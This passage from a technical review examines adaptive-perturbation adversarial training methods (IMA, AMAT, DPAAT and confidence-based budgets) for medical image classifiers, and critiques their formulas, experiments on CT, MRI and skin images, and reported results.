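5. It updates the stored size.

The update has two cases. If the network classifies both the clean image x and the attacked image x′ correctly, the attack has not reached the boundary and the size grows:

εᵢ ← εᵢ + Δ

Otherwise the size moves halfway towards the distance at which the attack crossed:

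εᵢ ← (‖x′ − x‖ + εᵢ) / 2

A cap, ε_max, limits the size of every image.

Suppose an image has a stored size of 3.0, and the PGD steps are 0.6 long and run in a straight line. The first three steps reach a distance of 1.8 without changing the diagnosis, and the fourth reaches 2.4 and changes it. Bisection between 1.8 and 2.4 finds the boundary at 2.3, so the new size is (2.3 + 3.0)/2 = 2.65. If the boundary doesn't move, the next two updates give 2.475 and about 2.39, and the size approaches 2.3.

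If training has pushed the boundary out beyond 2.65, the next attack fails and the size grows by Δ. On CIFAR-10, Ma and Liang set Δ to 0.03, so the size would become 2.68. In one version of their CT experiment, Δ was 2.0 and the cap was 12, so an image could go from the starting size to the cap in five expansions. The argument that IMA estimates margins better depends on gradual expansion, and steps this large are hardly gradual.

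The printed pseudocode for IMA leaves open two details that anyone reimplementing it would have to settle. First, it returns the last midpoint of the bisection without checking which side of the decision boundary that point is on. If the point is on the correct side, the rule enlarges the perturbation size even though the attack found the boundary. Second, it doesn't define x′ for a clean image that the network misclassifies. If x′ is the clean image itself, the distance is zero and the stored size halves.

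### When does the expansion stop?

Without some balancing force, IMA would enlarge every perturbation size until it reached the cap. Ma and Liang argue that attacked images from neighbouring classes provide this force by pushing the boundary in opposite directions.

Consider one point on the boundary between melanoma and naevus, where the network gives the two diagnoses probabilities p₁ and p₂. If an attacked melanoma and an attacked naevus both land there, their combined cross-entropy loss is

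−log p₁ − log p₂ = −log(p₁p₂) ≥ −log[ ((p₁ + p₂)/2)² ]

For a given sum of p₁ and p₂, the product is largest when they are equal, so the loss is lowest when p₁ = p₂, which means the point lies on the boundary. Moving the boundary there would not lower the loss, so later attacks reach it at the same distance and the perturbation sizes stop growing. Ma and Liang call this the equilibrium state.

The argument assumes that the attacked images of the two classes have the same distribution along the boundary. If three naevi and one melanoma land on the same point, the loss is −3 log p₂ − log p₁, where p₂ is the predicted probability of a naevus and p₁ that of a melanoma. With only two diagnoses, the loss is lowest at p₂ = 0.75, so the network learns to classify the point as a naevus. The boundary then shifts towards the melanoma, which reduces its margin and increases that of the naevi. Ma and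 Liang expect this to continue until the local densities of the two classes match.

They describe IMA as a heuristic and leave a rigorous analysis to later work. Their calculation shows that a balanced state would be stable, but not that training reaches one. They also leave out the loss on clean images because it falls quickly in their experiments. The assumption is most doubtful for rare diagnoses, since a common benign lesion can supply many more attacked images than a rare malignant one. Their CT collection doesn't test that case because its training classes are nearly equal in size, with 1,022 infected and 1,000 uninfected slices.

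A shortage of images also weakens the balancing force. The expansion around a melanoma image stops at the right place only if the training set contains naevus images on the other side of the boundary to counter it. IMA drew a boundary almost midway between the classes on a two-dimensional toy dataset with plenty of points. In high dimensions, many images have no counterpart across the boundary, and Ma and Liang concede that IMA then overestimates their margins. Their evidence is that clean accuracy on validation images rises early in IMA training and then slowly declines, whereas it doesn't decline in ordinary training.

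Their remedy is to choose when to stop. The longer IMA trains, the larger the sizes can become, so the number of epochs sets the balance between clean and robust accuracy. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing, one training run gave these networks:

| Epochs | Largest possible size (L2) | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at attack size 1 | Accuracy at attack size 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
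| 10 | 0.83 | 91.59% | 52.74% | 0.28% |
| 30 | 2.5 | 89.89% | 69.85% | 20.58% |
| 60 | 5.0 | 88.98% | 69.64% | 32.42% |

A user could keep the last network whose validation accuracy is above a chosen minimum. This is convenient because one run produces a range of networks, but the trade-off remains. Between epochs 30 and 60, IMA's clean accuracy fell by 0.9 points, while its accuracy rose by 12 points at the largest attack size and did not improve at size 1.

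The better argument for IMA is that a badly chosen cap does less harm. On CIFAR-10, raising the maximum L2 size from 1 to 3 lowered IMA's clean accuracy from 89.35% to 88.31% and MMA's from 88.02% to 82.11%. With fixed-size training, clean accuracy fell from 83.25% at size 1 to 71.05% at size 2, and training at size 3 didn't converge. Ma and Liang tested these networks at size 0.5 but trained none with a fixed size below 1, so the comparison leaves out the fixed sizes most likely to do well.

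### COVID-19 on CT slices

Ma and Liang tested IMA on 2,482 CT slices from hospitals in São Paulo, about half of them from patients with COVID-19. They trained a ResNet-18 to separate infected from uninfected cases and set aside 400 slices for testing, 200 of each kind. They assigned slices at random, so slices from one patient may be in both the training and test sets.

The table gives accuracy under 100-step PGD at several L2 perturbation sizes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a size of 5 is a root-mean-square change of 5.7 grey levels. DDN uses an attack that searches for the smallest successful change, and GAIRAT gives more weight to training images near the decision boundary. IMA, MMA, DDN, TRADES, GAIRAT and friendly training all had a maximum size of 30.

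| Training | Clean | Size 1 | Size 3 | Size 5 | Size 10 | Size 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.75% | 9.98% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed size 10 | 93.50% | 92.25% | 89.50% | 83.50% | 53.50% | 0% |
| Fixed size 20 | 95.25% | 25.50% | 20.00% | 21.50% | 22.50% | 3.00% |
| Fixed size 30 | 85.25% | 6.25% | 1.50% | 2.00% | 5.00% | 23.00% |
| TRADES | 97.25% | 12.75% | 10.25% | 11.00% | 19.75% | 48.75% |
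| IMA | 91.25% | 90.25% | 87.75% | 83.25% | 57.00% | 0% |
| MMA | 89.00% | 88.50% | 84.25% | 80.00% | 57.50% | 0% |
| DDN | 90.25% | 88.50% | 84.75% | 78.75% | 59.75% | 0% |
| GAIRAT | 92.50% | 88.25% | 72.50% | 50.25% | 12.50% | 0% |
| Friendly | 90.00% | 88.00% | 81.50% | 64.25% | 16.00% | 0% |

Mixed training at a fixed size of 10 matched or beat IMA at every attack size up to 5. It correctly classified nine more clean slices and one more slice at size 5. IMA correctly classified 14 more slices at size 10. Differences this small are within sampling error, which suggests that the two methods performed about equally.

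Ma and Liang used IMA to choose the fixed size of 10. The sizes IMA has stored by the end of training are estimates of the training slices' margins, and they based their choice on the distribution of these estimates. They conclude that fixed-size training with an appropriate ε takes far less computation and should be good enough for this task, since only a malfunctioning scanner would produce much noisier images. IMA would then be used to choose ε, and the hospital would use a network trained by the simpler fixed-size method.

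Obtaining the distribution requires a full IMA run, which offsets some of the computation saved. Ma and Liang reply that trying every fixed size from 0 to 30 would take even more computation. But searching only 10, 20 and 30, the three values in their table, would have identified 10 without IMA.

### Accuracy that rises with the attack

In the TRADES row, accuracy rises from 10.25% at size 3 to 48.75% at size 30. Every change permitted at size 3 is also permitted at size 30, so true robust accuracy at size 30 can't exceed 10.25%. On at least 154 of the 400 slices, the attack at size 30 failed even though the attack at size 3 had succeeded.

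One possible cause is that the attack's steps are too long. In training, the lengths of the PGD steps add up to four times the perturbation size. If the test attack follows the same rule, each of its 100 steps is 1.2 long at size 30, ten times as long as at size 3, and can jump over the small regions where the network makes mistakes. The network may also have become so irregular that its gradient at one point poorly predicts the loss a short distance away.

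Training had failed too. A network trained for robustness at size 30 should easily withstand size 1, but this one's accuracy fell from 97.25% to 12.75%. Teymourian and colleagues' FGSM-trained network failed in the same way, as did the fixed-size networks trained at 20 and 30. These three rows therefore don't show how well TRADES or fixed-size training works at a sensible size.

Another version of the paper reports TRADES on the same task with the maximum size lowered to 12, and there it kept 93.75% clean accuracy and 78.25% at size 3. That version also changes the picture for the other methods:

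| Training, maximum size 12 | Clean | Size 1 | Size 2 | Size 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.00% | 9.50% | 0% | 0% |
| IMA | 94.50% | 93.75% | 92.00% | 90.75% |
| MMA | 94.25% | 93.50% | 91.75% | 90.00% |
| TRADES | 93.75% | 91.25% | 84.75% | 78.25% |
| Fixed size 12 | 97.25% | 9.75% | 11.50% | 13.00% |

IMA's apparent large advantage over fixed-size training here arises only because the fixed-size network failed. That network's accuracy under PGD rises with attack size, while its accuracy under AutoAttack falls from 12.00% to 10.50% to 8.75%, so PGD was missing adversarial examples. Ma and Liang say that such results contradict common understanding and leave them for future work.

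IMA did better with the smaller cap. Its clean accuracy was 94.50% instead of 91.25%, and its accuracy at size 3 was 90.75% instead of 87.75%. The number of epochs also differed, 100 against 40, so the cap may not be the reason, but the result doesn't support the claim that IMA is insensitive to its settings on CT slices. IMA with a cap of 12 also did slightly better than fixed-size training at 10, but neither version compares those two networks in the same experiment, as a hospital would need.

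The version with the cap of 12 describes its results as averages of three runs, but the figures in its CT table look like single runs. Every entry is a multiple of 0.25%, or one slice out of 400, which an average of three runs usually would not be.

### Outlining organs on MRI

Ma and Liang also adapted IMA to segmentation, where a network outlines an organ instead of naming a diagnosis. They measured the Dice index, which is 100% when the predicted and true outlines coincide and 0% when they don't overlap. IMA can only find a boundary if each output is either right or wrong, so they counted an outline as right if its Dice index was above 60%.

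| MRI collection | Ordinary training, clean Dice | Best fixed size, clean Dice | IMA, clean Dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | 79.61% | 75.14% | 89.68% |
| Hippocampus | 75.26% | 71.25% | 76.05% |
| Prostate | 74.18% | 66.32% | 82.40% |

IMA improved on ordinary training even without an attack, and it beat every fixed size under attack. Ma and Liang attribute the gain to the small training sets, in which well-placed attacked copies reduce overfitting. This is consistent with Tsipras and colleagues' finding that adversarial training can help when there are few training images. But the size of these gains is very uncertain, because Ma and Liang tuned IMA's step and cap on one validation scan for the heart and two for the prostate, and tested on only three heart scans and five prostate scans.

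### Measuring with a network that is still learning

IAAT, MMA and IMA all measure margins with the network they are training. If that network wrongly places its boundary close to a typical naevus, the methods assign the image a small perturbation size, and the resulting weak attacks do little to push the boundary back. The methods also overestimate some margins, because PGD seldom takes the shortest route to the boundary. A fitted size can therefore be too small or too large, and users can't tell which from the method alone.

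IAAT and IMA partly address this by postponing the measurements until the network has learned a meaningful boundary. IAAT has a warm-up period, and IMA can start from a network trained on clean images. On CIFAR-10, Ma and Liang used ordinary training for 200 epochs and IMA only for the last 100. This also reduced the average time per epoch to 270 seconds, compared with 654 for fixed-size training. Since an ordinary epoch took 49 seconds, an IMA epoch must have taken about 710, so the saving came from using adversarial training in fewer epochs.

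Balaji and colleagues offer evidence that the fitted sizes reflect how ambiguous an image is. Images to which IAAT assigned small sizes often looked ambiguous and visibly changed class when perturbed, while images with large sizes kept their appearance. However, the paper shows only selected examples and doesn't count how often this pattern holds across the whole dataset. A simple medical test would be to compare the sizes fitted to skin lesion images with how often dermatologists disagree about them.

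Yang and Xu (2022), in *One Size Does NOT Fit All*, avoid some of the circularity by setting each image's perturbation size with a separate network trained only on clean images. That network's boundary stays fixed during adversarial training, so the sizes don't depend on a boundary that is still changing. But an ordinary network's boundary tends to run very close to the images, and its errors remain if the network isn't trained further.

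A newer approach combines margins with active learning, in which an algorithm chooses the examples a network learns from. *Active machine learning approach to adversarial training improves trade-off between natural accuracy* (2026) applies it to ordinary adversarial training, MART and TRADES. The paper reports gains in clean accuracy of up to 5.09% in its summary of the three methods, and 5.88% for TRADES with a ResNet-18 on photographs of house numbers. The approach could be added to training with a fixed ε, although results on house numbers can't show how it would affect diagnosis.

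### The patients nearest the boundary

Fitting the perturbation size to the margin gives the weakest protection to the images closest to another class. In dermatology, these would include early melanomas that resemble moles. If the network already misclassifies an image, IAAT and IMA train on it without any attack. The dishonest clinic that Finlayson and colleagues describe would choose borderline lesions, so the images with the least protection could be the ones most worth attacking.

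The usual reply is that large sizes can't protect these patients either. Where neighbourhoods overlap, a large fixed size would only lead the model to classify the overlap as the more common diagnosis. The CT experiment gives this some support. GAIRAT, which does the opposite of fitting by giving more weight to images near the boundary, kept 50.25% accuracy at size 5, compared with 83.25% for IMA.

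That reply holds only where the image is truly ambiguous. A melanoma may look distinctive to a dermatologist and still lie close to the network's decision boundary because the network has seen few like it. Such an image needs more training under attack, but a perturbation size fitted to its small margin gives it less. Distance from the network's boundary is not enough to distinguish this case from true ambiguity.

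Overall robust accuracy can rise while protection for a small group falls, so it won't reveal the problem. Neither Balaji and colleagues nor Ma and Liang report robust accuracy separately for the images with the smallest fitted sizes, and the CT tables don't separate missed infections from false alarms. Calculating both breakdowns requires only the trained networks and the test images. A clinic considering such a method should ask for both, measured with the same attack size for every patient.

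## Can the loss be used to set the size?

Measuring an image's distance to the decision boundary takes repeated attacks, and it works only if every output is either right or wrong. Every task has a loss, and using it adds little computation because training calculates it anyway. Two medical methods use the loss to give each image its own perturbation size: adaptive-margin adversarial training (AMAT), published by Ma and Liang in 2022, and dynamic perturbation-adaptive adversarial training (DPAAT), published by Li and colleagues in 2024. In its only published test, on skin images, DPAAT was more accurate than three other kinds of adversarial training on both clean and attacked images. However, it beat mixed training on clean images by less than a point, and its printed formulas have problems that make the method hard to reproduce.

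### AMAT: a threshold on the loss

Ma and Liang built AMAT for outlining organs, locating landmarks and detecting objects. They found that on these tasks a large fixed perturbation size can greatly reduce performance, while a small one may add little robustness. AMAT compares the loss on the attacked image with a threshold, ξ. This threshold comes from the losses of an already trained network on clean images and stays the same throughout training.

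In the form that Li and colleagues print, AMAT enlarges the size when the loss is below the threshold and refines it otherwise:

ε ← ε + Δε, if L(θ, x′, y) < ξ

ε ← (ε + ‖x′ − x‖) / 2, otherwise

The network then trains on the average of the clean loss and the attacked loss, as in mixed training.

The refining rule seldom shrinks the perturbation size. PGD raises the loss by moving the image away from the original, so it usually ends at the edge of the permitted region, where ‖x′ − x‖ = ε. The rule then gives (ε + ε)/2 = ε, which leaves the size unchanged. Suppose an image has a size of 0.30, Δε is 0.05, and the loss passes ξ only when the attack reaches 0.40. The size grows to 0.35, then to 0.40, and stops there. If the network later becomes more fragile around this image, so that an attack of 0.10 is enough to pass ξ, the size still stays at 0.40.

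IMA uses the same halving formula, but it first searches for the point where the network's answer changes, so ‖x′ − x‖ can be much smaller than ε. AMAT would shrink its sizes in the same way if the attack stopped as soon as the loss passed ξ. The printed rule has no such stop, so the size shrinks only when PGD ends inside the region, for example because its path turned back or clipping to the valid pixel range shortened the change.

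A loss threshold also only approximates the decision boundary when there are more than two diagnoses. With two, the boundary is where the loss is 0.69. With three, any loss between 0.69 and 1.10 can belong to either a right or a wrong answer. For example, a network that gives the correct diagnosis a probability of 0.40 has a loss of 0.92. Its answer is right if the other two probabilities are 0.35 and 0.25, but wrong if they are 0.50 and 0.10.

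### How DPAAT sets each size

Li and colleagues object that AMAT's threshold comes from outside and never changes. DPAAT replaces it with a comparison between images in the same batch. For every batch, it does the following:

1. It attacks each image with PGD at the ordinary size ε.
2. It calculates the adversarial loss increase for each image, ΔL = L(θ, x′, y) − L(θ, x, y).
3. It takes the average of these increases over the batch, M.
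4. It calculates an adjustment for each image, γ = ε · |ΔL − M| / M.
5. If ΔL is greater than M, it treats the image as fragile and sets the new size to ‖x′ − x‖ − γ. Otherwise it treats the image as stable and sets the new size to ‖x′ − x‖ + γ.
6. It produces a new attacked image at the new size and trains on that.

The reasoning is that an image whose loss rises sharply under attack is probably near the decision boundary, so a large perturbation would push it into another class. An image whose loss barely changes is probably far from the boundary and can take a larger one. If the final step runs PGD again, DPAAT needs about twice as many attack computations as training with a fixed size.

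The two cases in step 5 turn out to be a single formula. When PGD uses its whole allowance, ‖x′ − x‖ = ε. For a fragile image, the new size is then

ε − ε(ΔL − M)/M = ε(2 − ΔL/M)

and for a stable image it is

ε + ε(M − ΔL)/M = ε(2 − ΔL/M)

Since ΔL/M averages 1 over the batch, the new sizes average ε. An image whose loss doesn't change gets 2ε, the largest size possible unless the attack lowers the loss. An image whose loss rises by more than twice the average gets a negative size.

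A batch of four images with ε = 0.3 shows all of this. The average loss increase is 0.5.

| Loss increase, ΔL | ΔL / M | New size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.54 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.30 |
| 1.2 | 2.4 | −0.12 |

The sizes still average 0.30, but an image can't move a distance of −0.12, and Li and colleagues print no rule for this case.

The effect of the fourth image's negative size depends on how the program handles it. If the program replaces negative sizes with zero, the network trains on the clean image, much as it does in IAAT and IMA when it already gets an image wrong. The average size in the batch then rises to 0.33. A common implementation of the projection step multiplies the change by the ratio of the allowed length to the actual length. A negative allowed length would reverse the change, and the network would train on an image 0.12 away in the direction that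 lowers the loss.

Negative sizes may be common. In a linear classifier with two classes, a small attack raises the loss in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct diagnosis. If p averages 0.9 over the batch, every image with p below 0.8 gets a negative size, including many that are classified correctly. A misclassified image with p = 0.2 would get 0.3 × (2 − 8) = −1.8. Deep networks are not linear, but they also tend to be confident about most training images by the end of training, so a few difficult images account for most of the average rise in loss.

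A single outlier also changes the size for every other image in its batch. If 31 images have a loss increase of 0.2 and one has an increase of 10, the average is 0.51, and the 31 ordinary images each get a size of 0.48 instead of the 0.30 they would get without the outlier. If negative sizes are set to zero, the average size in the batch is 0.47, more than 50% larger than the stated ε. A program that works this way trains on stronger attacks than the fixed-size methods it is compared with, which could by itself raise robust accuracy.

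DPAAT only weakly resembles curriculum learning, although Li and colleagues say it amounts to that because M changes during training. As long as no size is negative, the average size stays at ε throughout training, so the attacks don't get larger over time. DPAAT also doesn't store any information about an image between epochs, whereas IAAT and IMA store a size for each image and adjust it gradually.

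### The synchronisation loss

DPAAT also adds a term to the loss that should keep the network's output on an attacked image close to its output on the clean one. If p is the list of probabilities for the clean image and q the list for the attacked image, the printed term, summed over the diagnoses, is

L_syn = −½ · Σ [ p · log( p/(p + q) ) + q · log( q/(p + q) ) ]

The total loss is the mixed-training loss plus β times this term. TRADES uses a similar penalty, but the measure here is symmetric in the two lists.

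As printed, the term has the wrong sign, so minimising it would push the network's outputs for the clean and attacked images apart. It equals log 2 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two lists of probabilities differ, but the stated purpose requires the divergence itself. With two diagnoses, the term equals 0.69 when the two outputs are the same. It falls to 0.54 when the network gives the correct diagnosis a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.4 on the attacked one, and to zero when the network is certain of opposite diagnoses.

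This may only be a misprint, and a negative β would correct it. But Li and colleagues don't give the value of β, so a reader can't tell what their program minimised.

### The test on skin images

Li and colleagues used 800 training images and 299 test images of each of three of the seven lesion types in HAM10000. They trained three standard networks (ResNet-34, Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121) and three lightweight ones for devices with little computing power (MobileNetV2, ShuffleNetV2 and SqueezeNet). All six started from ImageNet weights, and for the first 10 iterations only their final layers were trained. The training attack was seven-step PGD with an L2 size of 0.3. The table gives the average for each group of three networks.

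| Training | Standard networks, clean | Standard networks, 20-step PGD | Lightweight networks, clean | Lightweight networks, 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.81% | 12.00% | 70.77% | 12.56% |
| Adversarial-only | 70.41% | 63.14% | 67.83% | 61.35% |
| Mixed | 71.66% | 60.19% | 68.72% | 58.23% |
| AMAT | 71.45% | 61.58% | 68.01% | 60.42% |
| DPAAT | 71.93% | 65.46% | 69.48% | 63.81% |

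DPAAT lost 3.9 points of clean accuracy on the standard networks and 1.3 on the lightweight ones. Compared with adversarial-only training, it gained about 1.5 points on clean images and 2.4 under attack in both groups. Improving both is more interesting than improving only one, because a simple change in perturbation size normally raises one and lowers the other.

DPAAT's gain over mixed training was almost entirely in robustness. It scored more than 5 points higher under PGD but only 0.27 points higher on clean images with the standard networks. On a test set of 897 images, 0.27 points is two or three images per network, well within sampling error.

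In both groups, AMAT's clean accuracy and robust accuracy each fell between those of adversarial-only and mixed training, the two fixed-size methods. This is a weak test of AMAT, because Li and colleagues adapted it from segmentation and detection and don't give the values of ξ or Δε. If ξ were set too low, for example, few perturbation sizes would grow, and AMAT would be almost the same as mixed training.

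### More steps or a larger attack?

Li and colleagues also tested the networks with iterative FGSM (IFGSM), which repeats the FGSM step. Accuracy kept falling as they added steps. Under PGD, by contrast, the adversarially trained networks had exactly the same accuracy after 50 steps as after 20. These are the IFGSM results for the standard networks:

| Training | No attack | 1 step | 10 steps | 20 steps |
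|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial-only | 70.41% | 69.12% | 59.84% | 53.95% |
| Mixed | 71.66% | 70.19% | 56.32% | 45.87% |
| AMAT | 71.45% | 69.83% | 56.58% | 48.55% |
| DPAAT | 71.93% | 71.00% | 60.82% | 54.00% |

They suggest that the L∞ norm in IFGSM ignores the inner structure of the perturbation. But that wouldn't explain why the number of steps matters so much.

More likely, each IFGSM step moved the image further from the original. With mixed training, accuracy fell by 1.5 points after one step, 15.3 after ten and 25.8 after twenty, a nearly constant drop per step. When an attack has a fixed limit on the total change, most of the drop usually comes in the first few steps and accuracy then levels off. The steady decline suggests that the program either had no such limit or had one that ten steps didn't reach. Li and colleagues don't state the IFGSM perturbation size, so this is an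 inference.

PGD, by contrast, needs only two steps of 0.15 in a straight line to reach the limit of 0.3. Within such a small region the loss is probably almost linear, so later steps find nothing better. The unchanged accuracy after 50 steps therefore shows only that 20 steps were enough for this attack at this size. It isn't evidence that the networks can withstand stronger attacks, although Li and colleagues imply that it is.

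If this reading is right, the last column measures accuracy under attacks about twice as large as those in the column before. At this larger size, DPAAT's lead over adversarial-only training shrinks from 1 point to 0.05 on the standard networks but grows from 3.9 points to 5.7 on the lightweight ones. We can't explain this difference from the data, because Li and colleagues don't report how much results vary between repeated training runs.

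### What produced the gain?

DPAAT changes two things compared with mixed training, the perturbation sizes and the synchronisation loss. Li and colleagues tried each separately on ResNet-34 and MobileNetV2, with larger batches and twice as many epochs as in the main test. They show the results as a chart and describe them in words:

- With adaptive sizes alone, clean accuracy was higher than with adversarial-only training, and robust accuracy was about the same.
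- With the synchronisation loss alone, clean accuracy was the highest of all, but robust accuracy was lower than with adaptive sizes.
- With both, robust accuracy was the highest, and clean accuracy was still above that of adversarial-only training.

The DPAAT paper concludes that the adaptive sizes matter more than the synchronisation loss, but the comparison doesn't establish this for clean accuracy. DPAAT without its synchronisation loss is mixed training with adaptive sizes, and mixed training at a fixed size already had 0.9 to 1.25 points more clean accuracy than adversarial-only training in the main test. The clean images in the loss could therefore explain the whole improvement. The evidence is stronger for robustness, because mixed training normally loses about three points of it and the adaptive sizes seem to have recovered them.

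Testing several fixed sizes, such as 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, would have been more useful. Balaji and colleagues used a curve of results at different fixed sizes to show that IAAT did more than change the average size. DPAAT needs the same check because it may have trained with an average size well above 0.3, depending on how the program handles negative sizes.

### Limits of the DPAAT study

The study covers one dataset, cut down to three equally common lesion types. This removes the imbalance between common and rare diagnoses, where a method based on relative difficulty might help or harm most. Li and colleagues say that predictions became more even across the three types under DPAAT, judging by the shading of confusion matrices for two networks. They also say that the effect of the adjustment γ and performance on large datasets still need study.

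An L2 size of 0.3 is very small for a clinical photograph. Another skin study, *Reversing Skin Cancer Adversarial Examples by Multiscale Diffusive and Denoising Aggregation Mechanism* (2022), tests a defence that adds noise to the image and then removes it before classification. The study uses L∞ attacks of 2/255 and 6/255, including AutoAttack. On a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, those limits allow L2 changes of up to 3.0 and 9.1, about 10 and 30 times the size in the DPAAT experiments if the pixel scale is the same. Nobody knows how DPAAT would perform at those sizes, and Li and colleagues didn't run AutoAttack at any size.

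Several published averages also don't match the figures they summarise. The six-network average for ordinary training on clean images is given as 73.96%, but the two groups average 73.29%. For adversarial-only training under ten steps of IFGSM, the published average is 56.56% but should be 57.88%, which reduces DPAAT's claimed advantage in that test from 3.75 points to 2.4. Other mistakes make DPAAT look worse than it should. For example, the group averages give it a 5.4-point advantage over mixed training under 20-step PGD, but Li and colleagues claim only 4.93.

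A second table gives precision and recall, where recall is the share of each lesion type that the network finds. When every type has the same number of test images, average recall equals accuracy. DPAAT's average recall on the standard networks is 73.10%, but its clean accuracy is 71.93% and its accuracy under 20-step PGD is 65.46%. The two tables must come from different runs or different images, or one of them contains errors. The 1.2-point gap between average recall and clean accuracy is four times DPAAT's lead over mixed training.

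The paper's largest gains are in mean average precision, which measures how well the network's confidence separates each lesion type from the others. Li and colleagues claim a 20-point improvement over adversarial-only training on attacked images, but their own group figures show a 12-point improvement. In the same table, the standard networks with adversarial-only training score higher on attacked images (0.627) than on clean ones (0.600), which makes this measure hard to trust.

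### Sizes from the network's confidence

Two methods for everyday photographs also use larger perturbations for images that are easy for the network to classify, but they keep the sizes within limits. They calculate the size from the network's output probabilities alone, so they don't need an additional attack to set it.

Fakorede, Atsague and Tian (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget*, measure how vulnerable an image is by its probability gap d, which is the probability of the correct class minus that of the strongest wrong class. They then set

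ε_i = ε · exp(α · d)

The gap ranges from −1 for a confident mistake to 1 for a confident correct answer. With ε = 8/255 and α = 0.58, the perturbation sizes range from 4.5 to 14.3 grey levels, and an image on the decision boundary gets 8. The exponential keeps the size positive however difficult the image is.

The argument for the rule is that a fixed-size attack raises the loss most on images whose clean loss is already high. The proof approximates the loss by a straight line, so that the increase is ε times the length of the gradient, and assumes that a higher loss always means a longer gradient. That assumption holds for a linear classifier with two classes, but in a deep network two images with the same loss can have gradients of very different lengths. Ranking images by confidence may therefore give a different order from ranking them by loss increase. DPAAT's ΔL has the advantage of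 measuring an attack's effect directly.

Fakorede and colleagues' experiments used attacks of 4/255 for the first 80 of 110 epochs and adaptive sizes after that. These are their results with adversarial-only training and an 18-layer network:

| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Fixed size | 84.10% | 47.95% |
| | Adaptive size | 83.78% | 49.96% |
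| House numbers | Fixed size | 92.27% | 45.94% |
| | Adaptive size | 91.45% | 49.73% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Fixed size | 48.83% | 17.91% |
| | Adaptive size | 51.21% | 19.75% |

Robust accuracy rose by 2 to 4 points, and clean accuracy changed by −0.8 to +2.4 points. Unlike the DPAAT results, these are averages of three runs and include AutoAttack. They still don't show how much of the improvement comes from giving each image its own size, because the first 80 epochs also differ from ordinary fixed-size training.

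Their tests of different values of α on CIFAR-10 help separate the two effects. A small α makes the sizes almost equal, so training is close to using 4/255 for 80 epochs and then a fixed size of 8/255. The next table is for a wide ResNet and includes the possible range of sizes, calculated from the formula.

| Training | Sizes in grey levels | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
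| Fixed size | 8 | 86.21% | 51.92% |
| α = 0.10 | 7.2 to 8.8 | 88.93% | 51.67% |
| α = 0.30 | 5.9 to 10.8 | 88.29% | 52.58% |
| α = 0.58 | 4.5 to 14.3 | 86.82% | 54.16% |
| α = 0.85 | 3.4 to 18.7 | 85.11% | 54.02% |
| α = 1.20 | 2.4 to 26.6 | 83.75% | 53.50% |

When the perturbation sizes were almost equal, clean accuracy was already 2.7 points higher than the fixed-size network's, with nearly the same robustness. The easier start therefore explains the gain on clean images. Raising α from 0.10 to 0.58 increased robustness by 2.5 points but reduced clean accuracy by 2.1 points, so the trade-off remained. Above 0.58, both declined.

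A separate test without the 80 easier epochs supports the same conclusion. The adaptive sizes lowered clean accuracy from 86.21% to 84.39% and raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 51.92% to 53.87%. Since most training images have a positive gap, the rule also raises the average size above 8/255. A somewhat larger fixed size might produce a similar trade-off, but Fakorede and colleagues didn't train a model with one.

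Their comparison with MMA, however, shows that finding each image's margin by search left the network less robust than using a single fixed size. Croce and Hein's evaluation had left this open because the networks differed. On the same wide ResNet, MMA and fixed-size training had almost equal clean accuracy (86.29% and 86.21%), but under AutoAttack MMA scored 44.52% and fixed-size training 51.92%.

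Fakorede and colleagues also propose a version that replaces the gap with the spread of all the probabilities around that of the correct class. It would be a poor choice for a diagnosis with two possible answers, because the spread then depends only on how far apart the two probabilities are, not on which is larger. A melanoma that the network classifies as a naevus with 95% confidence would get the same large perturbation as one it classifies correctly with 95% confidence. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, this problem is much milder, and the two versions performed about equally.

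### Sizes from a ranking

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*, rank the images in each batch by the network's confidence in the correct class. In a first test on CIFAR-10 with single-step training, they split each batch of 128 into 32 groups by confidence and changed the perturbation size for one group at a time. Lowering it from 8/255 to 4/255 for the four least confident images raised clean accuracy by 1.06 points, accuracy under PGD by 0.47 and accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack by 0.41. Larger perturbations could set off catastrophic overfitting when applied to low-confidence images, but high-confidence images tolerated them.

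This is the most direct evidence that hard images should get smaller perturbations, because only the size for one small group changed. Strong attacks on the few images that the network already gets wrong reduced both robustness and clean accuracy, so greater robustness does not always mean lower clean accuracy.

The full method turns the ranking into a size with

ε_i = ε + κ · [ tanh(r − τ₁) − tanh(τ₂ − r) ]

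Here r is the image's rank, κ is 2/255, τ₁ is 8 and τ₂ is 120. The tanh function rises quickly from −1 to 1 around zero and is almost flat elsewhere, so about eight images at one end of the ranking get sizes near 4/255, about eight at the other end get sizes near 12/255, and the roughly 112 in between keep 8/255. The average stays at 8/255, as it does in DPAAT when no size is negative, but here an outlier can affect another image's size only by moving that image one place in the ranking.

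Zhao and colleagues state the sorting order backwards. They say that they sort images from most to least confident, but their formula gives the smallest perturbation sizes to the images ranked first. Following both statements would give the most confident images the weakest attacks, the opposite of what they intend.

When Zhao and colleagues removed this rule from their method, clean accuracy fell from 82.67% to 81.70%, and accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 60.44% to 59.54%. At the end of training, the drop in clean accuracy was slightly larger, but accuracy under PGD was no worse without the rule. The adaptive sizes therefore improve clean accuracy by about one percentage point and may not improve accuracy under attack. The rest of the method changes the labels of misclassified images and penalises abrupt changes in the network's output.

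The results also show why it matters that DPAAT was not tested with AutoAttack. Under ten-step PGD, the complete method scored 60.44%, and TDAT, the earlier method it builds on, scored 56.36%. Under AutoAttack, they scored 48.08% and 48.06%, so the lead fell from about four points to 0.02. DPAAT's lead over adversarial-only training was about 2.4 points under PGD, which is also the attack DPAAT trained on.

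The four methods differ in what they measure and how far they let the sizes vary:

| Method | What sets the size | Possible sizes |
|---|---|---|
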